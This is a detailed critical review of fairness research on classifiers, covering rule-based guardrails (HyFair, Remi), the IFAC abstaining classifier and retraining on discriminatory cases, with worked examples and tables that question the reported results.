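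PG1's 2,670 false blocks are hard to reconcile with the reported precision of its rules. The paper gives a precision of 0.99 for the whole tree. If the tree captures 2,234 discriminatory cases at that precision, it should capture only about 23 other people. With 2,670 false blocks, the guardrail's precision is 46%, so more than half of the people it blocks are not discriminatory cases. The rules' average precision, 0.97, is less informative because it gives every rule equal weight and could mask one large, very imprecise rule.

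Akash and colleagues attribute false blocks to narrow boundaries that boxes cannot follow exactly. This could explain the few false blocks on PG3 and PG4, but on PG1 the same boxes should also have lowered the tree's precision. The PG1 guardrail leaves only two discriminatory cases, while the rules miss about 16, so it seems to cover a wider region. On PG5, too, the guardrail removes more cases (1,948) than the extracted rules capture (1,732). Akash and colleagues may have used a different tree for the guardrails, or a looser standard for which leaves to block, but they do not explain the difference.

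The count of 2,250 is also puzzling because it is lower than the printed population code implies. In that code, e − r has a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, so about 9.6% of applicants, nearly 2,900 people, should fall between −5 and 0. The data or the counterparts must differ from the printed code.

### Why PG5 resists

PG5 has the weakest results of the six programs. Akash and colleagues attribute this to its "probabilistic Bernoulli logic", meaning that the program decides partly by a random draw. PG5 comes from *Optimized Scoring Systems*, in which Rudin and Ustun present two points systems for predicting arrest. One predicts an arrest whenever the total exceeds a fixed threshold. The other converts the total into a risk, such as 26.9% for a score of 0, 50.0% for a score of 1 and 73.1% for a score of 2. PG5 probably uses a risk like this as the chance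 of a "high risk" decision.

Suppose the program classes a person as high risk with probability p and the counterpart with probability q, using a separate draw for each. The two decisions then differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Even if age makes no difference, the decisions differ half the time when both risks are 50%, and 39% of the time when both are 26.9%. PG5 gives different decisions to 48% of its pairs, so many of its 3,286 "discriminatory cases" could be due to random draws, whose outcomes no rule about a person's features can predict.

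The results fit this explanation. Remi's tree labels 63% of the pairs correctly, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common label. Its best rule has nine conditions, captures 63 cases and has a precision of only 50%. Akash and colleagues say the rules correctly identify ages between 20.5 and 21.5 as the main driver of discrimination, but a rule this weak gives that claim little support. OneR, a much simpler method that builds its rules from a single feature, captures more cases than Remi's usual tree (about 1,858), at a precision of 52%.

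The guardrail isn't much better than chance either. It withholds 3,515 of the 6,908 decisions, including 1,948 discriminatory cases, while withholding the same number at random would catch about 1,672. A more sensible test for a program like PG5 would compare the two probabilities directly, much as HyFair compares scores. This would detect a real effect of age without counting every chance difference in outcome as discrimination.

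### From readable programs to neural networks

PG2 shows that Remi can recover a cause completely, including a limit on prior offences that is easy to miss in the code. But PG2 is easy for a decision tree to describe, because the program compares single features with fixed values. Remi already needs 95 rules for PG1, where the code subtracts one feature from another. A neural network combines many features at once, and the networks in the Remi experiments take 13 or 16 features, while the programs take four or five.

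Correlated features are also a problem, and Rudin considers them a basic objection to explaining one model with another. In recidivism data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation could accurately predict a model's decisions from race even if the model never used race. A reader can catch such a mistake about PG2 by looking at its code, but can't check a network the same way by looking at its weights.

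Akash and colleagues acknowledge that they can validate rules for neural networks only indirectly, by measuring how many discriminatory cases the guardrail removes. A rule that relies on a correlated feature could pass that test too. A more direct test, which they do not report, would be to train a network on PG2's decisions, confirm that it had learned the same dependence on sex, and see whether Remi still extracted the right rule.

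## Experiments that block decisions at inference

Besides the six hand-written programs, Akash and colleagues tested guardrails on neural networks, using HyFair's rules in one paper and Remi's in the other. Both papers draw on the same 20 networks, of which AC1 to AC12 predict income from census data and BM1 to BM8 predict responses to a bank's marketing.

### The guarded classifier

For a classifier f and a set of rules R, Akash and colleagues define a guardrail g that equals 1 if the non-protected features of an input x satisfy at least one rule in R, and 0 otherwise. The guarded classifier is then

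f_g(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 0

f_g(x) = ⊥ if g(x) = 1,

where ⊥ means that the applicant gets no automatic decision. Take the bank's rule from earlier, "income above $33,500 and savings of at most $8,500". The woman who earns $42,000 and has $6,000 in savings satisfies it, so the bank's program withholds her decision. Her male copy has the same income and savings, so the program withholds that decision too, and the two no longer receive different treatment. This can fail if a rule uses a feature that changes with the protected attribute. For instance, a rule that mentions "husband" could withhold the man's decision and let the woman's refusal through.

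The bank can do three things with an applicant who satisfies a rule. It can withhold the decision, but to someone who needs a loan this is a refusal until somebody acts on it. It can send the case to a loan officer, and the result then depends on how well the officer decides. Or it can relabel the case by giving both members of the pair the same decision, which somebody has to choose. Either approving or refusing everyone who satisfies the rule ends the discrimination, but approving them may lead to bad loans, and refusing them takes loans away from people who would have received them. Relabelling also changes some decisions for false blocks, people whom the classifier already treated like their counterparts.

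Akash and colleagues mention all three options, but Remi's published algorithm withholds output, and the reported tests measure only withholding. HyFair's guardrail also withholds output. Neither paper tests relabelling or has people decide the withheld cases.

The Remi paper states that the rules should be chosen to leave little discrimination while keeping false blocks and lost accuracy small. However, its algorithm turns every leaf labelled discriminatory into a rule, without weighing these aims against each other. A bank that wanted fewer false blocks would have to drop the less precise rules itself.

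### HyFair: one search, with and without rules

To test HyFair's rules, Akash and colleagues ran the same search twice on each original network, first without the rules and then with them. They left out BM4 and BM7, the two networks they treated as certified fair, which left 18. The search uses simulated annealing, a random method that usually moves towards inputs with a higher k but sometimes accepts one with a lower k to avoid getting stuck. Each search ran for up to four hours, and the results are averages of ten runs. Akash and colleagues also searched retrained versions of every network, with and without rules.

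The guarded original had the lowest maximum k of the four versions on 12 of the 18 networks, but this count overstates how much the rules helped. They lowered the maximum k on all 18 networks, though by one or less on ten of them. On AC3, it fell from 20.0 to 19.7, which was the lowest of the four because both retrained versions stayed at 20.0.

The rules had a much larger effect on the number of discriminatory cases that the search found, though this varied greatly between networks:

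| Network | Cases found | Share of tested inputs | Maximum k | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 1,927 → 2,316 | 53% → 69% | 20.0 → 18.1 | 9.3 → 9.1 |
| AC2 | 2,245 → 955 | 88% → 38% | 19.0 → 18.2 | 14.0 → 14.2 |
| AC10 | 1,838 → 804 | 52% → 22% | 16.9 → 16.0 | 11.3 → 13.0 |
| AC12 | 1,662 → 7 | 71% → 0.3% | 20.0 → 19.2 | 15.7 → 17.7 |
| BM1 | 5,358 → 22 | 57% → 0.2% | 9.0 → 5.8 | 5.2 → 4.7 |
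| BM2 | 730 → 727 | 6.5% → 6.4% | 9.0 → 8.4 | 4.6 → 5.1 |

The count fell by more than 90% on eight networks, including AC12 and BM1, and by 37% to 74% on another eight. It barely changed on BM2, where the guarded runs had a mean of 727 and a standard deviation of 761, so the guardrail must have worked far better in some runs than in others.

The increase on AC1 can't mean that the guardrail created discrimination. The network is unchanged, and if the rules treat all copies of an input alike, withholding decisions can only remove discriminatory cases. The search must have found more of the existing cases. With one region closed off, it probably spent more time in others where discriminatory cases were even more common. Chance may also have contributed, since the increase of 389 is smaller than the original runs' standard deviation of 553.

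The same caution applies to the successes. On AC12, the search found seven cases of severe discrimination per run among roughly 2,400 tested inputs, but more may exist. The guardrail made such cases much rarer among the inputs tested, but those that remained were as severe as before or worse, with an average k of 17.7.

AC1 also casts doubt on HyFair's negation test, which checks that k is lower for inputs that break a rule. AC1's rule passed easily, with a mean k of 12.7 for inputs that satisfied it and 1.1 for inputs that broke it. Yet with the guardrail in place, the search still found more than 2,000 cases with an average k of 9.1. The inputs sampled for the negation test must have missed large discriminatory regions outside the rule.

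Testing with the same search also favours the guardrail, because the rules describe the neighbourhoods of the worst cases that this kind of search finds, and a different method might find others. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, which compares two copies of a network, as Fairify does, and explores the paths through them for an input on which their decisions differ. PyFair found discriminatory cases that baseline testing had missed, and others that remained in networks already retrained to reduce bias. The paper reports no test of guardrails, but a different search could likewise find discriminatory cases in a guarded network where the first search found none.

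The HyFair paper also gives inconsistent results for AC2. According to its overview section, mitigation cut the number of cases from 2,245 to 769.6 and the share of tested inputs that were discriminatory from 87.7% to 36.3%. The results table has the same starting values, but it lists 955.0 cases and a share of 37.6% for the guarded original, and 836.0 cases and a share of 37.8% for the network with both retraining and rules. The difference is modest, and the table is the better source because it lists all the versions side by side.

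### Remi: rules tested on collected cases

Akash and colleagues tested Remi on all 20 networks. For each income network, they collected discriminatory cases separately with Themis, ExpGA and LIMI, running each tool for up to an hour. For the marketing networks, they report results only for Themis. They then extracted rules from each set of cases, used the rules as a guardrail, and counted the discriminatory cases that remained and the decisions it wrongly blocked.

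On AC1, the guardrail withheld 3,062 (43%) of the 7,173 discriminatory decisions that Themis found, leaving 4,111. It also withheld 1,323 benign decisions, about 30% of the 4,385 it withheld in total. This share is similar on the other income networks (26% to 31% with Themis cases) and lower on the marketing networks (16% to 20%).

The percentage reductions look much better with the other two tools:

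| Network | Source of cases | Before | After | Reduction | False blocks | Benign share of withheld cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | Themis | 7,173 | 4,111 | 43% | 1,323 | 30% |
| AC1 | ExpGA | 26,647 | 4,234 | 84% | 1,187 | 5% |
| AC1 | LIMI | 38,049 | 4,294 | 88% | 1,901 | 5% |
| AC12 | Themis | 7,667 | 3,972 | 48% | 1,580 | 30% |
| AC12 | ExpGA | 23,401 | 4,209 | 82% | 1,432 | 7% |
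| AC12 | LIMI | 74,169 | 3,927 | 95% | 2,898 | 4% |

On AC12, about 4,000 cases remain whether the guardrail starts with 7,667, 23,401 or 74,169. Across all the income networks, the 36 starting counts range from 7,173 to 74,169, but the final counts all lie between 3,642 and 4,746. Even when Akash and colleagues add the guardrail to retrained networks, between 3,042 and 4,754 cases remain. If the final count is nearly fixed, the percentage reduction mostly reflects how many cases the search tool supplied.

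Akash and colleagues explain the larger reductions differently. They argue that ExpGA and LIMI supply more cases, from which the decision tree learns more precise rules. More data usually helps a decision tree, but better rules should leave fewer cases behind or block fewer people unnecessarily. The number left hardly changes, and LIMI's rules produce more false blocks than Themis's on all 12 income networks, with nearly twice as many on AC12. The LIMI collections may have contained more benign inputs, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it gives the explanation little support.

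Another possibility is that the larger collections contain many similar cases packed closely together. A few boxes could capture these easily while missing about 4,000 scattered cases each time. LIMI's collection for AC12 has 66,502 more cases than Themis's, yet the guardrail misses almost the same number (45 fewer). Applying the rules learned from LIMI's cases to Themis's cases would help settle the question. If the richer data produced better rules, far fewer than 4,000 of the 7,667 Themis cases should remain. The paper does not report this test.

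For now, the Themis results are probably the best guide to how much discrimination the guardrail removes across the input space, because Themis samples at random instead of concentrating on regions likely to contain discrimination. The guardrail removes 42% to 56% of the cases Themis found on the income networks and 61% to 69% on the marketing networks. This is useful, but about half of the known cases remain on a typical income network.

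The Remi paper is inconsistent about its best result. The abstract gives a maximum reduction of 70%, the summary of the neural network experiments gives 84%, and the results table contains a reduction of 94.71%, for AC12 with LIMI. The abstract's 70% roughly fits the Themis results, so it may be the most sensible of the three.

There is a larger discrepancy between the guardrail results and the extracted rules. On AC9, the rules capture 3,729 of the known ExpGA cases, or 41%. But the guardrail reportedly reduces the ExpGA cases on the same network by 81%, from 20,006 to 3,776. A guardrail can't withhold more discriminatory cases than its rules capture, so the two experiments must have used different rules or different collections of cases. The same problem appeared with the hand-written program PG5. BM7 and BM8 also have identical guardrail results on the original network, with 3,244 cases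 before, 1,074 after, and 471 false blocks. The two networks have different architectures, so one of these rows may be a copying error.

### Accuracy and the missing block rate

Both papers report that guardrails preserve accuracy. HyFair reports the same accuracy to two decimal places for the original and guarded versions of 17 of 18 networks. On the other, AC11, the reported accuracy drops from 82.19% to 81.19%, which looks like a typing error. In the Remi results, adding the guardrail to a retrained network never changes the reported accuracy.

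As with the hand-written programs, such results are almost guaranteed if withheld decisions do not count against the guardrail. Suppose a classifier decides 1,000 applications and gets 850 right. A guardrail then withholds 100 decisions, 70 of which would have been right. There are three ways to report accuracy:

- Ignoring the guardrail gives 850 out of 1,000, or 85.0%.
- Leaving out the withheld cases gives 780 out of 900, or 86.7%.
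- Counting every withheld case as a failure gives 780 out of 1,000, or 78.0%.

The first method always shows no loss, however many decisions the guardrail withholds. The second would normally change the figure at least slightly. HyFair's accuracy figures therefore suggest either that Akash and colleagues measured accuracy without the guardrail, or that hardly any of the test records satisfied a rule. In the first case, the figures don't measure the loss the guardrail causes. In the second, the guardrail would cause little loss, but it would also protect hardly any of the people in the data.

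Another problem with Remi's accuracy figures is a large, unexplained difference for AC10. The paper reports an accuracy of 78% with rules from Themis cases and 85% with rules from ExpGA or LIMI cases, even though the guardrail does not change the network.

A bank considering a guardrail would need to know the block rate, the share of its real applicants for whom the guardrail withholds a decision. Neither paper gives this figure for any neural network. Remi's false blocks show that the rules catch some benign inputs, but Akash and colleagues count them in collections full of cases from search tools, so they cannot be converted into a share of real applicants. The HyFair paper does not report false blocks.

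As a result, a guardrail that withheld every decision would score perfectly on HyFair's measures. The search would find no discriminatory cases, and accuracy would be unchanged because it is measured without the guardrail. HyFair's actual rules don't withhold every decision, but they may withhold many. For example, an unmarried American with an ordinary full-time job in the private sector and modest capital gains satisfies all the conditions printed for AC2's rule. Unless the full rule has other conditions that exclude such people, it would withhold a substantial share of decisions.

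Comparing each guardrail with random withholding would make both sets of results easier to interpret. Researchers could run the guardrail on census or bank records that they had not used to build it, report how many people it affects, and then withhold the same number of decisions at random. If the guardrail withholds 30% of decisions and removes 43% of the discriminatory cases, its rules are only modestly better than chance. If it removes 43% by withholding only 3% of decisions, the rules are very good at identifying discriminatory cases.

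### IFAC: setting the block rate in advance

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, begin with a limit on how many decisions the system may withhold. Their method, IFAC, adds a fairness check to selective classification, in which a classifier withholds the decisions it is least certain about and passes them to a person. IFAC also withholds decisions that look unfair, and it reverses some of them.

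Users specify the share of people who must get an automatic decision. Papers on selective classification call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of rules discussed earlier. In the main experiments, this share is 80%, so the block rate is about 20%.

IFAC first looks for groups at risk. It applies the classifier to a set of validation records and searches for rules that combine protected and other features, such as "women aged 60 to 69 who work in sales are predicted to have a low income". To measure how much the protected part matters, it calculates

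lift = share of the group with this prediction − share of comparable people outside the group with this prediction.

In an example from the paper, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of these women and for 40% of other people of the same age in the same occupation, so the lift is 50 percentage points. IFAC keeps a rule only if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01) and fewer than half of the comparison group get the same prediction. In the experiments, a rule must also hold for at least 85% of the group. Unlike Remi's rules, these identify the disadvantaged group.

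If a person falls into such a group, IFAC runs a second check called situation testing. It finds the ten most similar people in a favoured reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. It then compares the share of each set that had the favourable outcome in the training data. If eight of the ten white men have a high income but only three of the ten others do, the difference is 0.5. This is above the threshold of 0.3 used in the experiments, so IFAC treats the prediction as unfair.

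IFAC compares a woman with real people, whereas HyFair and Remi change the sex in her record to see whether the classifier changes its decision. IFAC's method avoids impossible counterparts, but the people it finds may differ from her in ways that matter. Lenders and colleagues give the example of a black woman in management whose prediction IFAC rejects because many similar white men have high incomes. Many of those men also have more education and work longer hours, so a reviewer could reasonably keep the original prediction. For a second woman in the same group, all of the similar white men match her in education and hours, so the case for overriding the prediction is much stronger.

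IFAC then combines the result of the fairness checks with v(x), the classifier's confidence in its own prediction:

| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | keep the prediction | withhold it |
| Unfair | withhold it | reverse it |

The confidence cut-off differs between fair and unfair predictions, and both cut-offs depend on the block rate. Suppose the block rate allows IFAC to withhold 200 of 1,000 decisions. A second setting, the unfairness weight, determines how many of those 200 it may use for unfair predictions. If the weight is 1 and IFAC finds 150 unfair predictions, it withholds all 150 and uses the other 50 for the fair predictions with the lowest confidence. If it finds 260 unfair predictions, it withholds the 200 with the highest confidence and reverses the remaining 60.

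Lenders and colleagues justify these reversals by arguing that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. This is plausible, but no one reviews a reversed prediction before it is issued. *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC* (Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2025) describes a prototype that displays IFAC's reasons. One of its screens shows four white women with an associate degree who work more than 50 hours a week. The classifier predicts a low income for all four. IFAC withholds three of these predictions. It reverses the fourth because the classifier's confidence in it was only 52%.

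### What IFAC achieved

Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on two datasets. The classifiers predicted income from census records, with race and sex as protected attributes, and reoffending from records of criminal defendants in Wisconsin, with race as the protected attribute. The researchers compared IFAC with the classifier alone and with a version that withholds only uncertain predictions. The classifiers were random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and neural networks.

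The gap in this table is the difference between the highest and lowest false negative rates among the groups. A false negative is a high earner predicted to have a low income, or a person who does not reoffend but was predicted to. Each cell lists the results for the classifier alone, uncertainty-only withholding, and IFAC, in that order.

| Task | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
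|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Random forest | 78 / 83 / 80 | 27 / 40 / 20 |
| Income | Neural network | 80 / 86 / 83 | 35 / 50 / 25 |
| Income | XGBoost | 81 / 87 / 84 | 33 / 65 / 29 |
| Reoffending | Random forest | 62 / 65 / 65 | 14 / 13 / 10 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 63 / 66 / 66 | 17 / 14 / 13 |
| Reoffending | XGBoost | 63 / 66 / 66 | 14 / 14 / 14 |

On the income data, withholding only uncertain predictions makes the classifier more accurate but makes its errors much more unequal across groups. With XGBoost, this method wrongly predicts low incomes for 80% of high-income black women and 20% of high-income white men. IFAC is about three percentage points less accurate than this method, but it makes the gap between the two groups smaller than it was with the classifier alone.

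Not every group benefits. With the random forest, the false negative rate falls from 57% to 44% for white women and from 60% to 49% for black women, but it stays at 57% for black men and rises from 33% to 37% for white men. With XGBoost, white women still benefit, but the rate stays at 62% for black women and rises from 57% to 61% for black men. The estimates for the smaller groups are imprecise, so the changes for black men and black women could be due to chance.

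These rates cover only the people who still get an automatic prediction, so withholding a mistake improves the rates even if nobody corrects it. Suppose a classifier misses 57 of 100 women with high incomes, and IFAC withholds 30 of those 57 predictions. The false negative rate drops from 57% to 27 out of 70, or 39%, before a reviewer looks at any of the cases. This is a fair way to measure the automatic part of the system, but the 30 women are better off only if the reviewer decides correctly.

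With an unfairness weight of 0.25, IFAC reverses most of the unfair predictions instead of withholding them. This brings the groups' rates of favourable predictions closer together but lowers accuracy. Both effects are larger when IFAC is allowed to withhold fewer decisions.

IFAC is weaker on the reoffending data. With XGBoost, it does no better than withholding uncertain predictions. Both methods also widen the classifier's gap in false positive rates from 15 to 18 points and its gap in favourable predictions from 16 to 18. Lenders and colleagues think the criteria for calling a prediction unfair were too strict. When they lowered the threshold for situation testing from 0.3 to 0, the differences between racial groups almost disappeared with the random forest. But at 0, IFAC treats every prediction that matches a group rule as unfair, regardless of the comparison with similar people.

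## Experiments that retrain classifiers on discriminatory cases

A guardrail leaves the classifier unchanged and withholds some of its decisions. Retraining is meant to remove the discrimination from the classifier, so every applicant still gets an automatic decision and nobody has to review withheld cases. But retraining risks changing decisions for anyone, including people the classifier already treated like their counterparts.

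### The standard recipe

ADF and EIDIG, the gradient-based search tools, share a retraining recipe that later experiments often borrow. As Huang and colleagues describe it, engineers:

1. search the classifier for discriminatory cases;
2. draw a random sample of 5% of them;
3. give each sampled case a new label by majority vote;
4. add these cases to the original training data and train the classifier again.

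Suppose a search finds 10,000 discriminatory cases in the bank's classifier, so the sample contains 500. One of those 500 is the woman who earns $42,000 and has $6,000 in savings, whom the classifier refused. A majority vote normally gives each case the label that the most classifiers predict. If three out of five classifiers predict "lend" for her, her case enters the training data with that label.

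The bank needs a procedure like this because search tools generate most of their cases artificially, so no record exists of whether these people repaid a loan. But the voting classifiers may share the bias they are supposed to correct, especially if they were trained on the same records. If most of them refuse the woman and approve her male copy, her label will be "refuse", and the retrained classifier will learn from one more example of discrimination. The bank could avoid this by adding both members of the pair with the same label, but the recipe does not require it.

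Even with good labels, retraining doesn't guarantee that a classifier will stop discriminating. Training reduces the average error over all records, and 500 extra cases would make up less than 2% of a dataset with 30,000 records, so the classifier can get many of them wrong without raising that average much. It can also learn the right answer for the added cases and still discriminate against similar applicants.

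### What a rule could contribute

The recipe needs only cases, not rules. A rule such as "income above $33,500 and savings of at most $8,500" could improve it in three ways:

- It could select the test cases. The bank would retrain on the known cases that satisfy the rule, so that the extra data concentrate on one failure cluster.
- It could mark out a region to sample from. The bank would make up new applications with incomes and savings in this range, including some unlike any that the search found.
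- It could determine where a penalty applies during training. The bank would then minimise

prediction error + λ · (average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over counterfactual pairs in the region),

where f is the classifier's score and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty needs no new labels, because it only pushes the two scores towards each other.

Akash and colleagues don't make clear which of these retraining methods HyFair uses. In their overview, they say they use the test cases behind the rules to fine-tune the network, which usually means training it further from its current weights. Their algorithm also passes the rules to the training step. But in their experiment section, they mention only "data augmentation" with discriminatory cases and cite earlier tools that do the same. So the results probably come from added test cases alone, without sampling inside the rules or a penalty. They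 don't state in that section how many cases they added or how they chose the new labels.

The experiment can therefore show whether retraining works, but not whether the rules improve it. Testing the rules would require retraining each network twice, once on cases that satisfy a rule and once on the same number of cases drawn at random.

### HyFair's retrained networks

Akash and colleagues retrained 18 networks and searched them with the same simulated annealing that they used to test the guardrails. They then added the rules to the retrained networks and searched again. This table gives the number of discriminatory cases found per search, with their share of all tested inputs in brackets:

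| Network | Original | Original with rules | Retrained | Retrained with rules | Accuracy before and after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 1,927 (53.3%) | 2,316 (68.6%) | 1,172 (32.5%) | 1,113 (30.9%) | 81.81 → 81.22 |
| AC3 | 1,794 (58.0%) | 82 (2.8%) | 2,230 (70.5%) | 1,891 (59.7%) | 83.29 → 82.25 |
| AC6 | 2,623 (91.5%) | 209 (7.4%) | 312 (10.9%) | 286 (10.0%) | 82.04 → 80.86 |
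| AC8 | 2,072 (57.0%) | 857 (24.1%) | 3,089 (81.3%) | 3,135 (82.4%) | 82.45 → 81.65 |
| AC11 | 987 (73.8%) | 435 (32.7%) | 767 (57.5%) | 614 (46.0%) | 82.19 → 80.85 |
| BM2 | 730 (6.5%) | 727 (6.4%) | 2,169 (19.2%) | 751 (6.6%) | 90.27 → 89.86 |
| BM5 | 1,608 (16.0%) | 520 (4.6%) | 264 (2.6%) | 182 (1.8%) | 90.26 → 89.81 |

Retraining without rules lowered the count of discriminatory cases on 12 of the 18 networks and raised it on six. The count fell from 2,623 to 312 on AC6 but rose from 2,072 to 3,089 on AC8. After retraining, the search found less than one case per run on AC4, AC7 and BM8, but about three times as many as before on BM2. On all six networks where the count rose, the share of tested inputs that were discriminatory also rose, so longer searches alone do not explain the increases.

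Retraining lowered accuracy only slightly. Akash and colleagues report a loss of at most 2%, and the largest drop in their results is 1.34 percentage points, on AC11. These figures are more informative than the accuracy figures for guardrails, because a retrained network decides every case.

The case counts are less precise than they look. Akash and colleagues say that they averaged ten runs of every experiment, but the counts for eight of the networks retrained without rules, including AC6, have a standard deviation of 0.0. This is expected for AC7, where the search found no cases. The figures for the other seven are probably from single runs, because a random search that finds hundreds of cases would almost never find the same number ten times. Two runs that found 3,074 and 3,103 cases would produce the mean of 3,088.5 and standard deviation of 20.5 reported for AC8. The changes on AC6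 and AC8 are large compared with the variation between runs on the original networks, so at least their direction is probably right.

Adding the rules to a retrained network lowered the number of discriminatory cases on 14 of the 18 networks, sometimes only slightly. On AC8, the rules removed 59% of the cases from the original network but none from the retrained one. The rules probably came from the original network and no longer matched where the retrained one discriminated. Akash and colleagues believe that retraining introduces new weaknesses and that HyFair would therefore have to run again to find new rules. Retraining also often raised the maximum k, even when it lowered the number of cases.

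On 12 of the 18 networks, the original network with the rules as a guardrail had fewer discriminatory cases than the retrained network without them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the guardrail can lower the count by returning no decision. On AC1, the guardrail did not lower the count, but retraining reduced it by 39%.

### Retraining in the Remi experiments

The Remi experiments use retraining as a baseline for the guardrails. Akash and colleagues retrained each of the 12 income networks three times, on cases from Themis, ExpGA and LIMI, and each of the eight marketing networks once, on cases from Themis. Of the 44 retrained networks, these six show the range of results:

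| Network | Source of cases | Cases before | Cases after retraining | Accuracy after | F1 after | Cases left by guardrail alone | Cases left by retraining and guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC3 | LIMI | 46,081 | 11,014 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 4,233 | 4,120 |
| AC9 | ExpGA | 20,006 | 8,120 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 3,776 | 4,391 |
| AC11 | ExpGA | 16,445 | 24,718 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 4,746 | 3,739 |
| AC6 | Themis | 7,559 | 10,522 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 3,851 | 3,042 |
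| AC12 | LIMI | 74,169 | 11,208 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 3,927 | 3,086 |
| BM5 | Themis | 3,288 | 3,862 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1,028 | 908 |

Retraining sometimes reduced discrimination with no apparent loss of performance. Retraining AC9 on ExpGA cases cut the number of discriminatory cases by 59%, while accuracy rose slightly and F1, a measure of how well the network identifies high earners, rose from 0.56 to 0.65. But retraining AC11 on ExpGA cases increased the number of discriminatory cases by 50%.

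The results depend heavily on the search tool. Retraining raised the number of discriminatory cases found on 15 of 20 networks with Themis, on three of 12 with ExpGA, and on none with LIMI. Retesting the old cases could only have lowered the counts, so Akash and colleagues must have searched the retrained networks again, at least where the counts rose. A new count depends on how many cases exist and how easily the tool finds them. The second factor matters less for Themis, which samples at random, and its results are the least favourable to retraining.

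The guardrail alone left fewer discriminatory cases than retraining alone in all 44 comparisons. But as with HyFair, it did so by withholding thousands of decisions, and many of the retrained networks no longer worked as classifiers.

### Networks that stopped working

For the income networks, F1 is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of high earners the network identifies correctly, b is the number of low earners it labels as high earners, and c is the number of high earners it misses. F1 is zero only if a is zero, which means that the network does not identify a single high earner. About 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicts a low income for everybody has an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of zero. Five of the retrained income networks have exactly these values.

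BM5 failed in the opposite direction. About 12% of the clients in the marketing data took out a deposit, so a network that predicts a deposit for everybody would have an accuracy of about 0.12 and an F1 of about 0.21. The retrained BM5 must predict a deposit for nearly everybody, because its accuracy is 0.15 and its F1 is 0.21. None of the eight marketing networks remained useful after retraining. Their F1 fell from 0.43–0.58 to 0.00–0.27.

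A network that gives everybody the same answer should have no discriminatory cases, since changing a person's sex cannot change the answer. Yet Akash and colleagues report more than 11,000 cases for each of the five income networks with an F1 of zero. Perhaps these networks give the same answer for nearly all real census records but varying answers for the artificial inputs that the search tools create.

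That explanation does not account for how closely the counts agree. Four of the five networks have either 11,208 or 11,209 remaining cases, even though they include three different architectures and cases from two search tools. Something other than the networks' decisions, such as an error in the test code, may have determined these counts. The two largest reductions from retraining, 85% on AC12 and 83% on AC11, both come from this group and should not count as successes.

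Three income networks ended up with an F1 of zero after retraining on LIMI cases, compared with one network each for ExpGA and Themis. LIMI is designed to produce realistic cases, so these results don't fit well with Akash and colleagues' warning that retraining can make a network collapse when the cases are unlike the data it learned from.

The training runs may have failed. If Akash and colleagues used the standard 5% sample, retraining AC12 on Themis cases added only about 380 records to a dataset of 32,561. So few records are unlikely to make a working network predict the same class for everyone. AC12 has 45 neurons in 11 layers, and such deep, narrow networks are often hard to train from scratch.

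HyFair's results also suggest that the collapse was avoidable. In its experiments, retraining lowered BM5's accuracy from 90.26% to 89.81%, and no network collapsed. The Remi results are therefore weak evidence that guardrails are better than retraining done well.

### Guardrails after retraining

Akash and colleagues also added Remi's guardrail to all the retrained networks. The guardrail removed between 33% and 88% of the remaining discriminatory cases, though the paper's text gives a narrower range of 39% to 84%. For example, retraining AC1 on ExpGA cases lowered the number of discriminatory cases from 26,647 to 15,687, and the guardrail then lowered it to 4,191.

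The guardrail alone would have achieved almost the same result, since it left 4,234 cases on the original AC1. Across the 36 comparisons on income networks, retraining followed by a guardrail left fewer cases than the guardrail alone in 18 and more in the other 18. Five of the 18 comparisons in which the combination left fewer cases involve the networks with an F1 of zero. On this evidence, a bank that plans to use a guardrail anyway gains little from retraining first.

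Retraining could still be worthwhile if it let the guardrail withhold fewer decisions, but the false-block counts don't clearly show that it did. They fell from 1,901 to 1,468 on AC1 with LIMI cases but rose from 1,377 to 2,497 on AC2 with ExpGA cases. The paper again doesn't report the total number of real applicants affected.

### An independent retest of retrained networks

Tests of retraining often use the same kind of search that supplied the training cases, so a network might only become better at passing that search. Huang and colleagues instead used PyFair, their solver-based search tool, to test an income network and three retrained versions of it, one retrained on cases from ADF and two on cases from EIDIG. The two EIDIG versions differ in whether the search updated its gradient information every five steps or never.

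They first estimated how common discrimination was by repeatedly drawing 100 inputs from the dataset and changing the protected attributes at random. They then ran PyFair on each network until it found a discriminatory case:

| Network | Share of sampled inputs that were discriminatory | Did PyFair find a case? | Search time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | yes | 8.5 |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | yes | 6.8 |
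| Retrained with EIDIG, updated every five steps | 1.00% | yes | 4.4 |
| Retrained with EIDIG, never updated | 1.24% | yes | 6.1 |

These are some of the best results for retraining. If the bank's applicants resembled the sampled inputs, discriminatory cases per 10,000 applicants would fall from 933 to between 100 and 261. The measurement is more relevant to real people than a count from a search tool, because it starts from the dataset.

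But PyFair still found a discriminatory case in every retrained network, and found it faster than in the original. Its searches stop at the first case, so they cannot show how many others remain. A bank could be satisfied with these networks if it wants to make discrimination rarer, but not if it wants a guarantee that there is none.

A low sampled rate doesn't rule out discriminatory cases in other networks either. The estimated rate was 0% for four marketing networks that had not been retrained, but Huang and colleagues found discriminatory cases in all four using solver-based search. Their retest of retraining covers only one original network, so it doesn't show how often retraining fails as badly as it did on AC8.

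### Editing selected weights

Retraining can change every weight in a network. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) tries to change only the weights that contribute most to unfair behaviour. Openja and colleagues argue that ordinary retraining may miss the neurons responsible, requires a lot of computation for large networks, and can lower accuracy.

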